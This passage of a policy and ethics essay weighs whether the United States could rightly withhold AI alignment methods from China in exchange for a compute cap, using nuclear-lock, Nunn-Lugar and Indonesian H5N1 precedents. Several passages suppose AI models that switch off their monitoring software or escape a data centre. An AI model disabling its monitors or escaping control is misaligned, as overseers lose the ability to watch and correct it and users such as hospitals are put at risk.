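The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less like a trade of alignment knowledge than it may first appear. Most recipients of nuclear aid were not the suppliers' main rivals and were far from having a bomb. Civilian nuclear technology also tends to increase the shared risk, so a supplier lost little safety by refusing to provide it, whereas an alignment method would normally reduce that risk.

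Nuclear suppliers also had leverage that sharing an alignment method would not provide. A reactor needs fuel and spare parts for decades, and a supplier can stop sending them. Renting China access to an aligned American model would be closer to this arrangement than handing over the training method. Finally, the condition worked after 1974 because most major suppliers imposed it together. If the American government demanded a compute cap in exchange for a method that a British laboratory was about to publish, China could wait for the publication.

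### Locks for an enemy's bombs

Nuclear safety devices are more like alignment advances. A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to stop anyone without the right code, such as a thief or a disobedient officer, from arming it. The lock makes a dangerous system do only what its owner intends, without making the explosion bigger. It can still encourage risk-taking, since a government may feel safer giving locked weapons to more military units.

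American engineers developed these locks around 1960, largely because the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe and worried about who could fire them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons there. His officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

Between 1961 and 1963, American officials let Moscow know what the locks on U.S. nuclear weapons did and why they were worth having. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech in December 1962. The Americans shared the principle but kept the designs secret, and they do not appear to have asked for anything in return.

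This is the best precedent for sharing safety knowledge without conditions, and it came only weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. But it is hard to tell how much good it did. The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its own weapons, but it already had strong reasons to keep them out of the wrong hands. The speech may also have helped Washington by reassuring Moscow that West German soldiers could not use American weapons on their own.

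Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, compares this decision with three later ones, which turned out differently.

| Country | Period | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Shared the general idea of the locks |
| China | 1990s | Did not share the locks |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Did not share the locks, but offered other help |
| Russia | From 1994 | Shared more complex safety and security methods |

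Ding explains the difference mainly by how complicated the technology was. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech. More advanced safety systems depend on practical knowledge that people can't fully write down, so experts from the two countries have to work together, often for years. The helping country must trust them not to reveal how its own weapons work. American and Russian weapons scientists built that trust after the Cold War, but American and Chinese scientists had much less time to do so.

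Alignment knowledge includes both kinds. If Chinese engineers could reproduce a fix from a short explanation, the United States could share it almost as easily as it shared the locks. If they needed months of help from American engineers, the two governments would face the same problem of trust.

Contact of this kind with China has a poor record. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began technical exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these ended in 1999 amid American accusations of nuclear espionage. The two countries opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there, and the American and Chinese experts who met at the centre in July 2026 were not there as official negotiators. An alignment exchange that depended on engineers working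 side by side could stop the same way.

Pakistan's case shows that a recipient may be suspicious too. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping to secure Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, including with night-vision goggles, helicopters and training. The Americans did not provide their coded locks because they feared revealing too much about their own weapons. Some Pakistanis also feared that the locks would contain a secret switch allowing Washington to disable their bombs. Chinese engineers would have a similar worry about a training method they could not fully examine.

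The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a further obstacle. It forbids the United States to help countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers make nuclear weapons, and lawyers could argue that providing a better lock counted as help, even though the lock reduced the danger. Laws that restrict the export of AI technology to China could likewise make it harder to share alignment methods, unless those methods are exempt.

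American safety assistance to Russia did come with conditions. A 1991 law funded the secure storage and destruction of Soviet nuclear weapons. Before the US could provide the money, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to, among other things, limiting its military modernisation, obeying arms control agreements and helping Americans verify that it had destroyed the weapons. On paper, the recipient accepted restraint and transparency in return for help with safety.

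The conditions proved hard to enforce. In 2002 the Bush administration would not certify that Russia was committed to obeying its arms control agreements, and new projects stalled for months. The delay left Russian weapons and materials less secure, which endangered Americans. Congress then allowed the president to waive the conditions, and later repealed them. An American threat to withhold an alignment method might end the same way if officials came to believe that Chinese models were dangerous.

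The programme was still a success in many ways, since it destroyed large numbers of weapons and let American officials see much of the work. But it relied mostly on offering money and equipment, which Russia needed in the 1990s because it could not easily afford to do the work alone, whereas China in 2026 can pay its own engineers. Moscow ended most of the remaining cooperation in 2014, when relations had collapsed and it no longer needed the help.

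### Indonesia's refusal to share flu viruses

The closest precedent for withholding something that would make everyone safer is Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples. At the end of 2006 or in January 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the World Health Organization (WHO). It wanted a guarantee that it would receive a share of the vaccines and other products companies made from them.

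For about fifty years, countries had sent flu viruses to WHO's laboratories for free. The laboratories studied them, WHO chose the strains that seemed most likely to spread, and companies made vaccines against them. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) reports that manufacturers typically produced 250 to 300 million doses a year and that most went to people in rich countries. Poor countries, which supplied many of the viruses, could expect little of the vaccine.

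Indonesia found its first human cases of H5N1 in July 2005 and sent samples to laboratories in the United States and Hong Kong until the end of 2006. In *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), Indonesian officials explained why they stopped. According to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), their complaints began in April 2006, when foreign scientists presented results on Indonesian viruses without asking or telling Indonesia. Others offered to name Indonesian experts as co-authors only when a paper was nearly finished. The officials said this broke WHO guidance from March 2005.

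In May 2006, eight members of one family probably caught the virus and seven of them died, raising fears that a pandemic was starting. After critics accused Indonesia of sharing genetic data with only a small group of researchers, it put its virus sequences in a public database. Late that year, a journalist confirmed to officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus that Indonesia had given to WHO's network. The officials called this another breach of the guidance and proof that the system was unfair.

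The refusal worried health experts because H5N1 was changing. Scientists needed new samples to check whether it was becoming better at spreading between people and whether drugs still worked, and to prepare vaccines. Garrett and Fidler reported that up to 70% of infected people had died, and that most human cases since January 2006 had occurred in Indonesia. For comparison, they cited estimates that the 1918 flu pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people.

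A joint statement by WHO and Indonesia in February 2007 did not end the dispute. In March, the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million to build up vaccine production. According to Fidler's *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008), this did not break the deadlock either. Indonesia wanted a claim on the vaccines made from its viruses, which the grant did not provide.

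In a May resolution, WHO's members promised to share viruses promptly and the benefits fairly. They asked WHO's head to set up a vaccine stockpile, find ways to distribute pandemic vaccines at affordable prices and draft standard terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia agreed to start sending samples again. By August it had sent only three, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* (2007), and the ones that reached a Japanese laboratory in May contained no live virus. In September it shared some samples from two fatal cases in Bali. Indonesia decided again in early 2008 to send samples, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, but the underlying dispute continued.

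Indonesia wanted different terms for researchers and vaccine makers. In BioEd Online's interview *Siti Fadilah Supari*, the Indonesian health minister said her country was willing to share viruses for research, but a company that wanted to make a vaccine would have to negotiate with Indonesia first. She also demanded a contract with every sample setting out Indonesia's rights. Indonesia's approach is much like giving away an alignment method's central fix while charging for the commercially valuable details.

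No treaty clearly obliged Indonesia to share virus samples. The United States argued that withholding them would break international health rules that took effect in June 2007. Indonesia replied that the rules covered information about a disease, not the virus itself, and that countries own the biological resources on their territory. Fidler notes that the legal argument may have mattered less than who had the samples. Other countries had to bargain with Indonesia because they could not get those viruses anywhere else.

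### What Indonesia won

In 2011, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that use them provide benefits in return. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* covers viruses such as H5N1 but not seasonal flu.

A company outside WHO's network of laboratories has to sign a contract before it receives a virus. The WHO text of this contract lets makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two of six commitments:

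- donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as they produce it
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed amount of antiviral medicine
- reserve an agreed amount of antiviral medicine at affordable prices
- license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license it to them, or to WHO, without royalties

WHO can negotiate a vaccine share between 5% and 20%. Normally, the company may pass the virus on only to others who have signed such a contract, and disputes the parties cannot settle through talks go to binding arbitration.

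Companies that use WHO's flu network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. Most of the money helps countries prepare for a pandemic. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that contributions have totaled $350 million so far, and that WHO has supported 86 countries and signed more than 100 contracts. WHO has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

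Withholding therefore seems to have at least forced negotiations. Even before the framework existed, Fidler thought the 2007 resolution had shown other countries how useful withholding could be. But the framework took more than four years, and the 2009 flu pandemic, in which rich countries bought up much of the early vaccine, also strengthened the case for it. Indonesia won a system that helps developing countries in general, but not control over its viruses or a fixed share of the vaccines made from them.

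The main promise is also untested, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. No company has yet had to hand over a tenth of its vaccine while its own government demanded every dose. A contract signed between pandemics could be very hard to honor during one. The United States and China would face the same difficulty if an alignment deal required one of them to share an urgent fix during a crisis.

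H5N1 also did not become a pandemic while Indonesia was withholding virus samples. That outcome is weak evidence of how dangerous the refusal was, since a small chance of millions of deaths is a serious risk even if nothing happens. Whether Indonesia was right to take that risk is a separate question from whether the refusal worked.

Indonesia's threat was believable because it had already stopped sending samples and because it expected little from sharing, since it could not afford the vaccines that resulted. In terms of the earlier calculation, Indonesia lost only a small part of what the world lost when it withheld samples. An American government that feared Chinese accidents would have far more to lose by withholding its method.

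Indonesia could also keep bargaining after it had shared a sample, because the virus kept changing and new samples were still needed. A continuing supply of new alignment findings would give the United States similar leverage.

Indonesia's demands were fairly easy to meet, because rich countries could provide money, medicine and a share of the vaccine without becoming weaker than a military rival. China would risk falling further behind the United States if it accepted a compute cap. Indonesia was also a poor country demanding more from rich ones, and other developing countries supported it. A leading power that withheld safety knowledge from a country trying to catch up could not count on the same sympathy.

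Other countries have since claimed similar rights over viruses found on their territory, with mixed results. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* describes how Brazilian law delayed access to Zika samples during the country's 2016 outbreak. Once the virus spread to Puerto Rico, American researchers could collect samples there without accepting Brazil's terms. An alignment method could similarly lose its bargaining value if the rival can get it elsewhere.

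### Pathogen sharing in 2026

Governments are now trying to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that calls for a system of pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The Jakarta Post's *The Pandemic Agreement a step forward for equity and solidarity* (2025) describes Indonesia as a leading voice for including the system. But the members left the details to an annex that they have not been able to agree on.

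Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. On 1 May, WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time, and three weeks later the members extended the talks by a year. In July, African countries and the European Union put forward rival designs. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) explains that both would use a network of laboratories, existing databases of genetic sequences and legally binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, on what terms others could use them, and when a user's obligations would begin.

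Another dispute is over whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or set minimum requirements and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. More than 80 countries, many of them African, had submitted draft contracts by December 2025. With complete contracts, countries would know what they could expect before they shared anything, and companies would have less room to refuse particular terms.

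Genetic sequences are the part of this dispute most like alignment knowledge. A laboratory has to ship a live virus, so WHO can make the recipient sign a contract first. But anyone can copy a sequence, and a company may be able to start work on a vaccine without the virus. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, includes the objection that open access without registering users would make it impossible to tell who had used the data or what they owed. Publishing an alignment method would likewise make it impossible to tell who had used it or what they owed.

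If users have to register first, somebody can enforce the terms, but researchers may get the data more slowly during an outbreak. Similarly, sharing an alignment method only with named Chinese companies would let the United States keep track of who had it, but other developers' models would remain as dangerous as before.

The talks in September again ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates found the atmosphere calm and saw no reason to rush. They were still discussing whether to leave influenza viruses out of the new system, since the 2011 framework already covers them. In her *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*, Anne Huvos calls that framework the only functioning global system of its kind for public health.

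After another round in November, negotiators reaffirmed that they would finish the annex in time for the members' meeting in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). By then, more than twenty years will have passed since Indonesia stopped sending its samples. If two governments bargained over alignment methods this slowly, they would probably have nothing worth exchanging by the time they agreed.

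## Whether withholding safety knowledge is right

Indonesia's refusal helped it win better terms, but that doesn't make the refusal right. If the American government withheld an alignment method from China to get a compute cap, it would leave people in danger while it bargained, including people in countries with no part in the deal. Whether withholding the method is permissible depends partly on whether China has any claim to it.

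### Offers and threats

The same proposal can sound like an offer ("accept the cap and we will share the method") or a threat ("refuse it and we will keep the method"). Which one it is matters because most philosophers who write about coercion think that threats can coerce and offers can't. Coercion makes consent invalid, so if Washington had coerced Beijing into accepting a cap, Beijing could argue that its promise did not bind it.

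Most modern discussion of coercion starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off for refusing, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off for accepting. Nozick measured worse and better against the normal or expected course of events, which can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen.

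In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave. When the two comparisons give different results, Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient would prefer, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

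If American companies had always published their alignment methods, China could expect to get the next one. Should the United States then demand a cap in return, refusing would leave China worse off than it had expected to be, so the proposal would be a threat. If the companies had never published any, China would lose nothing it could have expected by refusing, and the proposal would be an offer unless the United States had a duty to share. The table gives the results of Nozick's test.

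| The leader's past practice | The leader has a duty to share | The leader has no duty to share |
|---|---|---|
| Always published | Threat | Threat, because the rival prefers the usual course of events |
| Never published | Threat, because the rival prefers what morality requires | Offer |

American companies fall between the two rows, since they publish many general ideas but guard the details of how they train their newest models. A demand for restraint is closer to an offer when made in return for those details than when made in return for research the companies would normally have published.

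A leader probably does not make a threat just by ending a voluntary practice of publishing safety research. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer. A company that stops publishing after years of doing so, without having promised to continue, is in much the same position. If stopping counted as a threat, cautious companies would also have a reason never to start publishing.

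The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes a stricter test from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. Under this test, a proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. China could instead look for its own fix, test its models for longer, or keep the faulty ones away from dangerous work. So even if withholding the method wronged China, it probably would not be coercive.

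An offer might be coercive if the party making it has blocked the alternatives. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island whose only available job pays barely enough to live on. He thinks the job offer is coercive if the employer has stopped the person from leaving, for example by preventing anyone from building boats. Washington restricts China's access to chips, which leaves Chinese researchers with less computing power for alignment experiments. That is a fairly small obstacle, since they already do a lot of safety research. But if Washington also banned American companies and universities from publishing alignment methods, so that China couldn't get them elsewhere, it would be acting more like the employer.

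Whether withholding is right also depends on what is demanded in return. Kiener notes that some philosophers object to proposals that tie a legitimate act to an improper demand, as when a blackmailer threatens to report a real crime unless the criminal joins a medical trial. A demand for a compute cap at least concerns the same danger as the alignment method. Withholding a safety fix until China dropped its controls on rare earths would be harder to justify.

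### A duty to rescue a rival

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) argues that people have a demanding duty to help strangers. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer thinks the distance to the person in danger makes no moral difference. In the strong version of his principle, we must prevent something bad unless we would have to sacrifice "anything of comparable moral importance". In the moderate version, we must prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer prefers the strong version, and later conceded that the moderate one makes the duty too easy to avoid.

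T. M. Scanlon asks for less in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when we could do so with only a slight or moderate sacrifice. He also counts the rescuer's earlier sacrifices, so the duty is not unlimited. *How Much for the Child?* (2012) similarly argues that a passer-by ordinarily has to make only a moderate sacrifice, even to save a child dying in front of them.

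Sometimes sharing an alignment method would leave the leader no worse off overall. In an earlier example, sharing a method lowered the leader's expected loss from a catastrophe by 6 points and set it back 3 points in competition. In such cases, all of these principles would require the leader to share, and the rival would not believe a threat to withhold. If the Center for American Progress is right that better alignment gives no lasting advantage, most cases may be like this.

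The question is harder when the leader would lose 8 points in competition and so end up 2 points worse off overall. A catastrophe is a loss of 100 points on this scale, so losing 2 points is as bad for Americans as a two-percentage-point rise in the chance of a catastrophe. A government would go to a lot of trouble to prevent that, and could reasonably say that Scanlon's principle does not require it to share. Singer's strong principle probably does require sharing, because the method is worth 8 points to China alone and would protect other countries too. This assumes that a point means about the same to each country, and that an American government may not give its own citizens' losses several times the weight of other people's.

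Officials who oppose sharing might reply that losing the lead would be about as bad as the danger the method prevents, because an authoritarian government could come to dominate others. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* argues that we should count harm to the recipient and to ideals, as well as to the helper, when deciding whether the harm from helping would be too great. A method that made Chinese surveillance systems more reliable might do little harm to the United States, but it could harm the people under surveillance and the ideal of political freedom. The duty to share is therefore strongest for a narrow fix, such as one that stops a model from switching off its monitors, and weakest for a method that makes any system obey its owner more reliably.

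Chinese companies choose to train dangerous models and could stop, so China is not much like a child drowning in a pond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) warns of moral hazard, in which some people take more risks because others have to help them if they get into trouble. Both points weaken China's claim to a free alignment method, though American companies also helped create the danger. People in other countries still have as strong a claim.

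Singer's duty to help applies only when the help works. In a postscript to his essay, he suggests that rich countries might refuse aid to a country that would not slow its population growth, if unconditional aid would not prevent famine in the long run. He denies that this is coercion, since no country has to accept aid. Similarly, the United States would have no duty to give China the method unconditionally if China would respond to safer models by deploying three times as many.

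But this defence justifies only conditions that make the method effective. Washington could require Chinese developers to use the method and not cancel its benefits by taking more risks elsewhere. It would need a different justification for a limit on training that mainly protected the American lead.

A leader also cannot excuse itself by pointing to others who could help. Singer argues that a passer-by has the same duty to save the drowning child whether or not other people at the pond are doing nothing. If five research groups knew the method, each would still have to justify keeping it secret.

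### Profiting from another's danger

A leader with no duty to give its alignment method away might still ask too much for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a seller who meets a lost, thirsty hiker in the desert and asks $1,000 for some water. Both benefit from the sale, since the hiker lives, but the seller seems to have taken unfair advantage. The unfairness is hard to explain. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, he gets 99.9% of the total gain, so the problem can't simply be that the seller took the larger share.

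Wertheimer thinks a fair price is what the water would cost in a competitive market, where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke similarly wrote in 1661 that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100.

Alignment methods have no market price, but we can judge whether an exchange is fair by asking what restraint several competing sellers would accept. In the earlier example, sharing left the leader 2 points worse off, and a two-year cap was worth 4 points to it. If each year of the cap is worth the same, a one-year cap would cover the leader's loss, and competition would push the terms towards that. China would gain 8 points from the method and lose 5 from a two-year cap, so it would still be 3 points better off, but the leader would be using its monopoly to get twice what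 it needed. If sharing made the leader better off even without a cap, the fair terms would require no restraint from China.

A seller can also fairly recover what it spent. A passer-by who can save a drowning man without effort should not charge him $100,000, but a professional rescue service can fairly charge for the expense of its boats. An American company that spent years developing an alignment method has a similar claim. But that claim does little to justify demanding a compute cap in exchange, because Chinese restraint would not repay the company's research costs.

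A better justification is that a compute cap could make people safer in both countries and elsewhere by slowing the race, whereas the hiker's $1,000 benefits only the seller. So a demand for two years of restraint may be fairer than the comparison with a competitive market suggests, provided the cap reduces the danger. The case is stronger if American companies accept limits too. If they used the two years to pull further ahead, the United States would be exploiting a danger it could have reduced by sharing its safety knowledge unconditionally.

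Some philosophers doubt that a freely accepted deal can be wrong. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) lays out the reasoning. If a seller may refuse to deal, and a voluntary deal that benefits both sides is no worse than refusing, then the seller may set any terms the buyer will accept. An American official could use this argument only after showing that the United States may refuse to share, which the duty to rescue puts in doubt. *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* argues that a duty to rescue can't fully explain why exploitation is wrong, so a leader might act wrongly by setting harsh terms even without such a duty. Ferguson, in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, challenges the common view that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair. If Ferguson is right, harsh terms that China freely accepted might be permissible, although China can consent only for itself.

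### Countries with no seat at the table

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. An AI system that escaped from a Chinese data centre could harm them as easily as it could harm Americans, and many of them use open-weight Chinese models. If the United States withheld safety knowledge while it negotiated with China over chip-hours, a clinic in Kenya might go on running a model that switches off the software that monitors it.

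Even a small change in risk can matter a great deal to people in other countries. If a catastrophe would kill a million of them, a method that lowered its chance by one percentage point a year would save 10,000 of them a year on average. The United States would leave these people out if it counted only American losses.

Singer considers people in a similar position in *Rich and Poor*, a chapter of his book *Practical Ethics*. He admits that conditional aid can be very harsh on poor citizens who have no say in their government's policies. He still thinks donors may withhold aid where it would be ineffective, because they can use the same resources to help more people elsewhere. This reasoning does not carry over to an alignment method, since giving it to China would not leave less of it for anyone else. A leader that withholds the method needs to show that doing so will produce something that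 protects the people it leaves exposed.

An American ally might care a lot about who wins the race, whereas a country that buys models from both sides might mainly want them to be safe. Washington can check its reasoning by considering whether the second kind of country would accept the delay for the sake of lower risk alone. If it would not, the United States is probably asking it to bear a danger for the sake of American advantage.

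Washington could consult such countries before withholding anything. It could also give the fix to their developers, who could apply it to the Chinese models they had downloaded. But if enough developers had it, it would probably reach China too, and the United States would have little left to bargain with.

### When withholding might protect more people

The best defence of withholding an alignment method is that the restraint it obtains from the rival might lower the risk by more than sharing the method would. People in Kenya could then be safer because the United States refused to share it, even though they had no say in the decision.

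Suppose, for illustration, that sharing the method would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point a year. The leader withholds it for two years and then shares it whatever happens, so the delay costs 2 points. Suppose also that withholding raises the chance of a deal from 10% to 30%, and that the deal would bring a further cut in risk on top of the method's own effect. The benefit of withholding is then

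(0.30 − 0.10) × the further cut in risk.

If the deal would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, withholding lowers the risk by 1 point on average but the delay adds 2, so the leader should share. If the deal would cut the risk by 15 points, withholding lowers it by 3 and the delay still adds 2, so withholding is better. The leader breaks even at 10 points. The next table also varies how much withholding raises the chance of a deal. It shows the net reduction in risk from withholding, in percentage points, after subtracting the risk added by the delay.

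| Further cut in risk from a deal | Chance of a deal rises by 10 points | Rises by 20 points | Rises by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 10 points | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 15 points | −0.5 | +1 | +2.5 |

A cut of 10 points is very large. In the earlier illustration, the total risk was only 11.8% if nobody did anything, and a deal lowered it by about 3 points more than free sharing did. If that is the difference, two years of withholding would be justified only if it raised the chance of a deal by about 67 percentage points.

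The defence therefore works mainly for people who think a catastrophe is much more likely than that and expect a deal to prevent most of it. A leader with these fears would also have the most trouble convincing China that it would withhold a useful method. If China were not convinced, withholding the method would add 2 points of risk and leave the chance of a deal at 10%.

### How far to trust the calculation

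Singer's own approach allows this kind of gamble. In *Rich and Poor* he prefers one certain unit of benefit to a 10% chance of five units, but he prefers a 50% chance of three units to the certain one. He nevertheless rejects the argument that rich countries should let people starve now to prevent a worse famine later, because the deaths would be certain while forecasts of population growth are notoriously unreliable. He also argues that those who refuse to help must show that their refusal will bring about the good result they expect.

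An American official would struggle to meet that burden. No two governments have ever traded an alignment method for restraint, so the rise from 10% to 30% would be a guess. If the true rise were only to 20%, even a deal that cut the risk by 15 points would not justify the delay. But the benefit of sharing is also uncertain. If there were only an even chance that Chinese developers would use the method, the delay would add 1 point of risk instead of 2. With the rise to 30%, a deal that cut the risk by 5 points would then be enough to offset the delay.

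There is also reason to distrust the officials making the estimates. The United States would gain commercially and perhaps militarily by keeping the method. The calculation counts only risk, not this gain, but the gain would give officials a motive to be optimistic about the deal. Even without lying, they could change the answer by rounding each guess slightly in the convenient direction.

Reversing the countries is a simple way to check for this bias. Suppose Chinese researchers had found the fix, and Beijing kept it secret until Washington lifted its chip controls, arguing that a more equal race would be safer for everyone. Many Americans would call that blackmail. To defend their own government's conduct, they would need a reason beyond the belief that the United States ought to win, such as evidence that a compute cap reduces risk more reliably than freer chip sales. A Chinese or Kenyan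 expert could assess that claim. Singer thinks some impartiality of this sort is part of what it means to make a moral judgment.

The Chinese government might also copy Washington and start withholding safety research as leverage. Chinese researchers now publish a good deal of it. If this added half a point of risk a year, the total risk from two years of withholding would rise from 2 points to 3, which would cancel the whole benefit of a deal worth 15 points. The damage could also last longer than two years, because a country that has started withholding its safety research may not stop when the deal is signed.

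### Limits on withholding

A deadline would limit the harm from a mistaken estimate. If the leader promised to publish after one year, the delay would do 1 point of harm. China could wait out a short delay more easily, so suppose the threat raised the chance of a deal by only 10 percentage points. With a deal worth 15 points, the average gain would be 1.5 points and the net benefit 0.5, compared with 1 for the two-year version, but the leader would lose half as much if the talks failed. The deadline would have to be hard to extend, since negotiators will often think a few more months could produce an agreement.

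An exemption for urgent fixes could do more. It might cover any failure that is already happening in models people use and could cause serious harm across borders. Suppose such fixes accounted for half the benefit of sharing. Releasing them immediately would reduce the loss from a two-year delay to 1 point, and a deal worth 5 points would make up for that loss if the remaining methods still raised the chance of a deal by 20 percentage points. They probably would not raise it that much, because China would want the urgent fixes most. Schelling's warning about loopholes applies here too, but a leader that can get a deal only by withholding urgent fixes needs a very strong case for the deal.

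The people bargaining with China should not decide what is urgent, since they would be tempted to withhold the most valuable fixes. A panel of safety researchers from several countries could decide instead, which would give some countries outside the talks a say. The panel would have to see the methods, so the risk of leaks would rise.

The leader should at least disclose the danger, whatever else it withholds. Washington could tell every government that certain models switch off their monitors, and under what conditions, without explaining how to fix them. Hospitals, for example, could then avoid using those models for important work. Preserving American leverage is a poor reason to leave users ignorant of a known fault, even though a warning might weaken that leverage by encouraging Chinese researchers to look for their own solution.

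### Whether Indonesia was right

Countries had shared flu viruses freely for decades, so Indonesia made a threat, judged against the usual course of events, when it stopped sending H5N1 samples. Whether it was also a threat by moral standards depends on whether Indonesia had a duty to share. Scanlon's principle, which requires help when the sacrifice is slight, does not establish that duty, because sharing required more than a slight sacrifice. Posting a sample is easy, but Indonesia would also have given up its only means of getting vaccine for its own people, who were among those in most danger.

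Indonesia's terms were reasonable, since the vaccines it wanted a share of were closely connected to the viruses it was supplying. It could even argue that it was the one being exploited. The philosopher Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation occurs when an earlier injustice lets one side gain more from an exchange, and the other less, than they otherwise would. People disagree about whether the gap between rich and poor countries is unjust in this sense, but a rich country that leads in AI could hardly claim that China was exploiting it in this way.

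Indonesia's refusal to send virus samples is much harder to defend as a way of protecting people, because it left scientists less able to tell whether the virus was starting to spread between humans. That put other poor countries at risk, including many that would have benefited from Indonesia's demands. Indonesia could have kept sending samples for this monitoring while barring companies from using them without a contract. Its health minister described much the same arrangement, but very few samples arrived.

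Indonesia was right to demand a fairer system but wrong to withhold the samples that scientists needed to detect a pandemic. An American government would have a weaker claim to better terms, because it is richer and already ahead. It could still behave better than Indonesia did by releasing urgent fixes at once and setting a date to release the rest.
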